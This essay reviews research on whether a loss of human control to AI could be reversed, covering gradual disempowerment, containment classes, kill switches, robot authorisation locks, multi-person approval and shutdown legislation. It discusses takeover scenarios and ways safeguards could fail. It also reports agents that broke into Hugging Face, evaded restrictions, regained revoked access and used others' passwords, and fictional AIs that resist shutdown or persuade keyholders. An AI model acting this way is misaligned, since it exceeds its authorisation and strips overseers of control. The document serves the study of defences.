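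If the alternative to a shutdown is disempowerment, comparing deaths may not help at all. Suppose AI systems run the world and keep everyone healthy and comfortable. Shutting them down would kill a billion people so that the other seven billion could govern themselves. Because of those deaths, a government might refuse even if it were certain that the loss of self-government would otherwise be permanent, and it might be right. The billion who expected to die would also have good reason to fight the shutdown, so an attempt might fail because too few people supported it.

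But the number of deaths depends on how quickly the shutdown happens. Kaczynski imagined people who "just turn the machines off", and *Darwin Turing Dawkins* describes a shutdown that takes a second. If AI ran the farms, people could spend ten years learning to farm while the AI kept working, then switch it off with far fewer deaths. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about organisations, arguing that what matters is the practical ability to take a task back rather than the nominal right to do so. A company or government may keep its legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, yet find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Independent backups, staff who retain their expertise and tested procedures for changing over would all make stopping easier.

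The risk of mass death is therefore a lasting barrier to switching off AI only if something also prevents a slow withdrawal. An AI system might resist the withdrawal, which would be a blocked reversal. Rival countries might exploit it, or voters might abandon it after two expensive years, and either would lead back to refusal. The claim that switching off would be suicide is strongest in an emergency, when people have to stop the AI at once, without preparation.

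### When people can no longer decide

All these calculations assume that somebody has the means to reverse the change. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), machines displace farming, as in Critch's story, and food runs short. People protest, but they have no economic or political power and robots greatly outnumber them. The few who turn to violence are killed, and most of the rest starve. These people would accept almost any loss to reverse what has happened, but they have no way to do it. This is a blocked reversal, even though the scenario doesn't require any machine to plot against them.

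To reach that point, people would have to lose their votes, their wealth and their ability to use force, because any they kept could help them recover the others. Voters can tax the owners of machines, and workers who can stop production have often won the vote.

*Gradual Disempowerment* cites Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital won't preserve people's power during very rapid growth. English landowners, for example, were rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost influence to entrepreneurs. But they lost it to other humans, and they stayed well off enough to have a say in what came next.

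*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that each decision made without people weakens their institutions' ability to judge the next one. In the end, people still vote, but they lack the expertise and standing to contest what AI systems decide. The paper treats this as the point where the process becomes irreversible. But losing expertise alone does not seem irreversible, because people can regain it if they have time to study and nobody stops them. A population that had only forgotten how to govern could therefore recover, though slowly and with difficulty.

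Force is the hardest form of power to regain. In the 1970s, Iran's government lived on oil and had a large army and a feared secret police, but it fell to a revolution in 1979 after oil workers went on strike, cutting off much of its income, and the army declared itself neutral. This shows that a government can fall even if it doesn't depend on its people's taxes. It also supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because both decisive acts were refusals by people whose work the state still needed, and it wouldn't have faced those refusals with automated oil fields and an automated army.

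Whether people lose control to AI also depends on whom the automated forces would obey. If they obeyed a president, most people would have lost their power to another human, who could still order a shutdown. That would be a dictatorship, possibly a permanent one, but not yet a loss of control to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to lose influence too, because they would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. But a president who relies on advice can still ignore it, so leaders would lose control to AI only if they never wanted to ignore its advice or if the machines wouldn't comply. The second possibility is much closer to the takeovers by misaligned AI that *Gradual Disempowerment* tried not to assume.

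### How deep dependence runs, and whether it reverses

Companies are adopting AI quickly, but the number that use it is a poor guide to the number that depend on it. If AI became unavailable, a company that used a chatbot to draft letters would adjust within a week, while one that had replaced its accountants with AI might be unable to pay its staff.

Skills can weaken quickly once people have AI to help them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it.

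This was an observational study, and the doctors were also doing many more colonoscopies in the second period, so tiredness or a different mix of patients may explain some of the fall. It also doesn't show whether their skill would have returned if they had stopped using the AI, which matters more for irreversibility. I would be surprised if experienced doctors couldn't relearn what they had known a few months earlier, but a generation that had never worked without AI would find it much harder to learn the same skill.

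On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that it affected about 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many of the computers by hand, and Delta Air Lines took about five days to recover. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. The outage shows how much a sudden failure can cost when few people have a backup. It is weak evidence about whether people could manage without the software permanently, because everyone was waiting for the same computers to be repaired.

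Europe's reliance on Russian gas is a better test of whether a society can end a dependence. According to the European Commission, Russia supplied 45% of the EU's gas imports in 2021 and 19% in 2024. The change was expensive. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, found that EU governments had set aside more than €500 billion since September 2021 to protect households and companies from energy costs. Part of that sum only moved the cost from customers to taxpayers, and Russia did not cause all of the rise in prices.

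Forecasts of what losing Russian gas would cost Germany had differed widely. In spring 2022 the head of BASF, a German chemical company that used a lot of gas, warned that an abrupt end to Russian supplies could destroy the German economy. Economists led by Rüdiger Bachmann estimated that a cutoff would cost Germany 0.5% to 3% of its output. Supplies fell over several months instead of overnight, so events didn't test either forecast exactly, but Germany had only a mild downturn. People who would have to pay for a shutdown of AI may likewise overstate its cost.

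Europe didn't choose all of this, since Russia cut off much of the gas. Europeans could also buy the same fuel from Norway and the United States, whereas replacing an AI system may require trained people who no longer exist. They also kept their votes, wealth and armies. The case supports the view that dependence is seldom permanent just because ending it is expensive, but it doesn't show what happens to people who have lost the means to decide.

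### Criticisms of the thesis

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, technology drives society and people hardly resist. He says that both scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas real societies also produce feedback in the other direction, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. People may also react to what they expect to happen, as when a rumour causes a run on a solvent bank. Jedlička therefore thinks that the path towards disempowerment could branch or reverse, and that fear of advanced AI might cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives.

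He overstates the first point a little. Kulveit and colleagues do describe one kind of corrective feedback, the "cultural antibodies" that societies develop against new dangers such as spam and online radicalisation, but they expect AI to change culture faster than the antibodies can form. They also argue that people would "not necessarily" notice the danger and work together to stop it, because companies that gain from automation would use their money to influence governments and public opinion.

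Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early years. A mass movement against AI that began soon would face governments that still rely on human police, officials and taxpayers. The same movement might fail thirty years later. His argument gives reason to doubt that people would gradually become powerless without a struggle, but they could still lose that struggle, and it could push a frightened government to automate its police.

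Researchers also disagree about whether people need to control AI at all. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. On this view, a town whose water supply is run entirely by AI has lost nothing important as long as the water stays clean and the town could have the system changed if it didn't. Kulveit and colleagues could accept that and still ask why the water would stay clean once nobody needed the townspeople. They also consider it an enormous loss if people live well but can no longer direct the economy's resources towards their own ends.

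Chin and colleagues cite a distinction by Adam Bales. AI systems might dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. Comfortable people who have only been disenfranchised may still have the means to take their role back, while people who have been incapacitated may not. Evidence of disenfranchisement therefore isn't evidence that the loss is permanent.

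It may also be hard to tell for some time who is losing power to whom. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete directly with AI agents. During that period, some people would gain influence and others would lose it, which could look like ordinary inequality.

Sienicki and Sienicki set a demanding standard for calling any such loss irreversible. The claim needs evidence about what removes people's realistic alternatives. Handing over decisions isn't enough, because people may still be able to replace the system or change the arrangement. Failing to recover for some period isn't enough either, because people might recover later. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the best candidate for removing those alternatives is automated police and armies, but no country has them yet on the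 necessary scale. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene, although they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for doing so.

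## Proposals to keep reversal possible and affordable

Planning for sudden emergencies has gone further than planning for gradual disempowerment. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (May 2026), Gruetzemacher bases his advice to governments on his distinction between extremely costly and impossible recovery. Governments need a plan for regaining control in cases where recovery would be extremely costly. He argues that no response plan can help where recovery is impossible, so governments should change conditions beforehand to make it possible.

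Officials in the middle of an incident might not know whether the AI could defeat a shutdown until they attempted one. Gruetzemacher partly allows for this, since he thinks containment might delay a permanent loss of control even if the AI kept trying to take over. So a response plan could be worth having even if the case later proved hopeless.

### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher divides the cases that are hard to reverse by cause. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately undermines human control and adapts to whatever people do. In an accidental one, no system is trying to undermine control. For example, many AI agents might react to one another so fast that they drain a financial market of cash before anyone can step in. This kind of accident stops once somebody breaks the connections that drive it.

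For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. For example, American stock exchanges pause trading when prices fall too quickly, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves its safe range. If the breaker fails, the system should disconnect. Against an adversary, he recommends a ladder of increasingly severe measures, an idea he takes from nuclear strategy. Each step needs authorisation from more senior officials than the last, and nobody relaxes a measure until they have verified that the threat is gone.

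It may be hard to tell an accident from an adversarial AI in the first hours of an incident. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face evaded restrictions and regained access after staff had removed it, which looks adversarial, but they were only trying to get the answers to a test. Mistaking an adversary for an accident is more dangerous than the reverse, because people would reset the system while the AI was still trying to escape. Gruetzemacher doesn't cover how to detect incidents, but he concedes that recognising the difference is very important.

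### Three classes of containment

Containment cuts off the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that an AI needs to operate at scale. Gruetzemacher groups the measures into three classes by how disruptive they are.

| Class | Disruption | Against an adversary | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system | Automatic kill switches, limits on how fast agents can act |
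| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Shutting down networks and groups of data centres | Emergency orders from regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting off power and factory production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

The boundaries between classes are vague, but he expects a large jump between Class 0 and Class 1. An AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many, so shutting down two or three would rarely be enough.

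Class 2 measures would probably harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care. He would reserve them for when human disempowerment is imminent, and would require very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level. A fast takeover might leave no time to gather that evidence or get that approval. In a footnote, he suggests that some protocols may have to default to a shutdown if nobody can reach the people in charge. That would protect against an AI that cut off the government's communications, but it would also let anyone able to cut off those communications cause a national blackout.

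### When a shutdown is worth its damage

Gruetzemacher proposes that a class of containment is justified once the damage from an incident exceeds roughly the damage the containment itself would cause. This rule would stop officials from blacking out a country over a stolen database, but read literally, it would also make them wait too long.

Officials should compare the cost of a containment measure with the expected future loss it would prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has copied its weights to ten data centres this morning and hasn't harmed anyone. Isolating the data centres would cost $1 billion. Waiting a week carries a 20% chance of a $50 billion loss, or an expected loss of $10 billion. Acting now would cost a tenth of the expected loss from waiting, but officials who counted only the damage so far would wait.

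Gruetzemacher seems to have this in mind for Class 2, where he says the *threat* must exceed the near-certain cost of a shutdown. Officials would find this difficult to judge because they would have to estimate the chance of something they had never seen.

A warning scale could help governments act without a precise estimate. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes levels from 0 to 5, based on signs such as deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes measurable harm, and at Level 5 corrective measures no longer work. A government could decide in advance what to do at each level. Some cases would be hard to place. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began in a controlled test but harmed another company.

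### Whether gradual disempowerment is only costly

Gruetzemacher classifies gradual disempowerment as an accident, and therefore as possible but extremely costly to reverse. This seems right as long as people can still withdraw slowly.

Circuit breakers are a poor remedy for gradual dependence on AI. Trading on American exchanges stops if the main share index falls 7% in a day, but a breaker of that kind would never trip if dependence grew by 7% a year. Resetting quickly would also return people to the dependence they started with.

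The classification also fails if the process runs to its end, because reversal becomes impossible once automated police and soldiers no longer obey people. Gruetzemacher includes being "unable to collectively decide" on a shutdown among the accidental causes, which is political refusal and may have little to do with cost. People can therefore refuse to reverse gradual disempowerment at first, then find reversal costly, and finally find it impossible. The right preparation depends on how far the process has gone.

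### Limits that intelligence cannot remove

To allow recoveries that would otherwise be impossible, Gruetzemacher wants security based on physical and mathematical limits that apply to any intelligence, so that it doesn't depend on outsmarting the AI. He takes this idea from two RAND works published in 2025. Geist and Moon look for such limits in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater consider how to build safeguards on them in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*. The candidate limits come from computational complexity, information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world.

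Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate the approach with two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. Alice and Bob add a defence each time AIvan's assumed capabilities increase. They take their keys offline, block radio signals, switch to encryption that should resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad.

A one-time pad combines the message with a random key of the same length. If the message is the digit 7 and the key is 5, Alice adds them and sends only the last digit of 12, which is 2. Bob subtracts the key and recovers the 7. AIvan sees the 2, but any of the ten digits could have produced it with the right key, and every key is equally likely. Being more intelligent doesn't help him, because the 2 contains no information about the message. This holds only if the key is truly random and secret, and if Alice never uses it again.

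AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that in chaotic systems, tiny uncertainties that nobody can fully remove grow until the future becomes unpredictable. If an error doubled every day, measurements a million times more precise would extend a forecast by only about 20 days, because doubling 20 times multiplies an error by about a million.

Such limits help only if an AI would have to overcome them to win. An AI that can't predict next month's weather, for example, may still be able to steal a password. *10 quick takes about AGI* objects that computational complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do, because its results mainly concern methods that solve every case of a problem. The particular case an AI faces may be easy. The one-time pad avoids this objection because its security doesn't depend on a problem being hard to compute, but AIvan could still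 read the message over Alice's shoulder.

### Locks on robots and power stations

Gruetzemacher gives two examples of safeguards he would build. The first would stop an autonomous robot, whatever its software did, unless it periodically received a new authorisation from equipment that people control. The robot's hardware would check the authorisation's cryptographic signature. The second would let people physically shut down every large power station and grid, and no cyberattack could override the shutdown. Restarting them would require two people with physical credentials.

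The robot lock stops the machines unless people agree to renew their authorisation, whereas an ordinary off switch leaves them running until people agree to stop them. Under the lock, an evenly divided committee would therefore stop the machines. The lock would not have changed the vote in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where a majority wanted to carry on. Renewal could also easily become a routine that nobody thinks about.

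Both measures have to be in place before an AI controls its own factories and guards. The AI running the factories in *AI 2027* could leave the lock out of the million robots they make each month, and those robots could keep people away from the power stations. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his examples need work by experts. He wants a full list of the conditions that keep recovery possible, but says it is unclear which organisation could take on such a large task.

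He also suggests monitoring equipment for engineering diseases. This would address physical irreversibility by preventing deaths, which cannot be undone. It would also make terrorism harder, so governments have a reason to do it even if they doubt that AI will ever rebel.

### Persuading the people with the keys

An AI that can't break out of confinement might persuade somebody to let it out. Around 2010, the Stuxnet program damaged Iranian centrifuges whose control computers were not connected to the internet. Somebody probably carried it in on a USB drive. In informal games, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded some of the people guarding him to let him out, although others refused.

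Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is never certain to work and that an attempt may expose the AI. They would require several people to approve an important action, or divide a secret among them so that nobody could use it alone.

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one keyholder, and each site needs three to agree. If their decisions are independent, its chance at a given site is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If it tries a thousand such sites at the same time, its chance of succeeding at least once is 63%. If it tries them one after another, and each failure has a 5% chance of leading to a report that puts every site on alert, its chance of succeeding before such a report is only about 2%. Prompt reporting therefore protects mainly against an AI that has to work slowly.

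The assumption of independence matters more. If a forged order from the president would convince all three keyholders 5% of the time, the AI's chance at each site is at least 5%, fifty times higher. Keyholders would need separate ways to check what they hear. Even that wouldn't help if they wanted the AI to have what it asked for, like the officials in *AI 2027* who talk to Agent-5 for hours a day.

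These defences probably wouldn't stop an AI as capable as Sable becomes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where it invents machines that nobody had thought to guard against. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present reliable safeguards only as a hypothesis to test, and they expect good ones to delay an AI and increase the chance of catching it. Against an AI that is only somewhat better than people, or one that still needs human workers, a delay could decide the outcome.

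### Measures that have to hold everywhere

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that many of these measures may achieve little unless most countries adopt them. The problem is worst for robot locks, because robots from a country without them would still obey the AI, and for data centre shutdowns, because copies of the AI could keep running abroad. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends closer international coordination and rapid, flexible containment measures, but neither recommendation gives a reluctant government a reason to join.

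Other measures benefit a country whatever its neighbours do. Manual controls on its power grid help it survive an ordinary cyberattack, and food reserves help it through a bad harvest. Governments could start with these while negotiating the rest.

### Making a shutdown cheaper

Gruetzemacher's other aim is to reduce the harm that containment would do, mainly by protecting food and medicine supplies and adding backup capacity to power systems. He points out that researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but that no state has acted on their findings to become more resilient.

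Suppose a national network shutdown would cost $2 trillion and would prevent a loss of $20 trillion. Officials should order it if they think the loss is more than 10% likely. If reserves and backups cut the cost to $500 billion, the threshold falls to 2.5%, so officials can act on weaker evidence, and a false alarm costs a quarter as much. The reserves and backups would save $1.5 trillion in a shutdown. If they cost $50 billion, they would pay for themselves as long as the chance of needing a shutdown were above about 3%, even without counting their value in other disasters.

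Making a shutdown less expensive may also deter an AI from rebelling, if it weighs its options like the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's story. Gruetzemacher argues that deterrence works only if the threat of a shutdown is credible, and the threat is more credible when people can afford to carry it out. But he notes that an AI that expects people to replace it soon might take large risks anyway.

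Even if a shutdown would do little harm, somebody has to order it. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to do so if they know the harm would be manageable. This is plausible when they hesitate because of the harm, but much less so when they fear losing a race. In *AI 2027*, for example, the committee could have switched off Agent-4 without killing anyone, but voted to keep it. Automatic circuit breakers partly avoid the problem because nobody has to give an order during the emergency, although people must still agree to install them and leave them enabled. Gruetzemacher doesn't recommend them for most Class 2 measures, because a false alarm could be catastrophic.

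The table matches the main proposals to the barriers they act on. The matching is an interpretation, since Gruetzemacher uses only two categories, costly and impossible.

| Measure | Barrier it acts on | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Manual shutdown of power stations | Blocked reversal | The harm from a blackout, and the need for someone to order it |
| Robots that need fresh authorisation | Blocked reversal, and refusal when people can't agree | Robots without the lock, and majorities that want to continue |
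| Approval by several people | Blocked reversal | Deception that works on all of them |
| Monitoring of equipment for engineering diseases | Physical irreversibility | Other ways of killing people |
| Food, medicine and backup power | Prohibitive cost | Opponents that can defeat a shutdown |
| Automatic circuit breakers | Refusal or delay during an accident | Slow changes that never trip them |

### Keeping irreversible decisions away from AI

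Preparation is easier if AI systems never gain the power to do something irreversible. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, argue that institutions should make sure no single system can cause a loss that people can't undo, so that safety doesn't depend on proving that an AI always behaves correctly. They define an irreversible decision as one with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. This definition is broader than physical irreversibility and covers all four barriers without separating them.

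They measure the control that a person, institution or AI system has as

control = λ × ι × ρ × φ

Here λ is the number of decisions the AI makes in a given time, ι is their average impact, ρ is the number of places where they take effect, and φ is the share that change something without anyone else having a real chance to reverse them. If people properly review every decision, φ is zero and so is the AI's control, however fast it works. But a reviewer who approves 1,000 proposals an hour has 3.6 seconds for each, so φ might be close to one in practice.

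Even a very reliable AI can be dangerous if it takes enough actions. If each of *N* independent actions has a chance *p* of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A system that took 10,000 actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing such a loss, would have about a 97% chance of causing at least one within a year. If people limited the number of actions that could cause an irreversible loss to 100 a day, the chance would fall to under 4%.

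Shu and Wei propose three boundaries: AI systems shouldn't make irreversible decisions on their own, directly control critical resources such as weapons or large computing clusters, or expand their own powers faster than a set rate without outside approval. They present a theorem that people stay in control if all three hold. The theorem is weaker than it sounds because its conditions already assume that people authorise everything important. The third boundary also lets an AI's powers keep growing at the set rate, and at that rate they would eventually pass any fixed ceiling unless the outside reviewers stepped in.

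The boundaries also have to be enforced, because agents can break rules. The agents at Hugging Face used other people's passwords without authorisation. Gradual disempowerment could also get past the first boundary, because it results from the combined effect of thousands of decisions to hand tasks to AI, each of which a company can usually reverse. Shu and Wei do expect competition to weaken the boundaries, since human review takes time and money.

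### Shutdown powers in law

American politicians have proposed several laws that would require AI systems to have an off switch. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July 2026. The Department of Homeland Security would require developers to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems, and could order them to use it after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could have to pay $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee on November 26.

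The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, that operators offer to others, and that brought in at least $500 million in revenue the previous year. It excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days before the sponsors introduced the bill, but the bill probably wouldn't have applied to it, because the attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill also wouldn't cover Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which OpenBrain is still using only internally when the committee votes. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and an AI could copy itself to many other machines in that time.

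Other efforts are at an earlier stage. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* lists an AI Emergency Button Act and a Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal agency would write standards for controlling AI agents. On September 16, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill also called the AI Emergency Button Act. *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models* (Chen, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order calling for an expert panel to develop new safety measures. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. The EU's AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure for systems it classes as high-risk, mainly on the basis of their purpose, but those rules don't apply yet.

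Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies who would give the order, which would help if a company refused to stop and the government wanted it to, but would make no difference if the government didn't want to stop either.

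Security experts who spoke to ITPro raised practical objections. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point said that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, so people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. Gary Barlet of Illumio warned that businesses could lose essential systems overnight. His concern is a reason to pair any shutdown law with backups for those businesses. Wilson's is harder to address, because a developer ordered to shut down its AI can do so only on the machines it controls.
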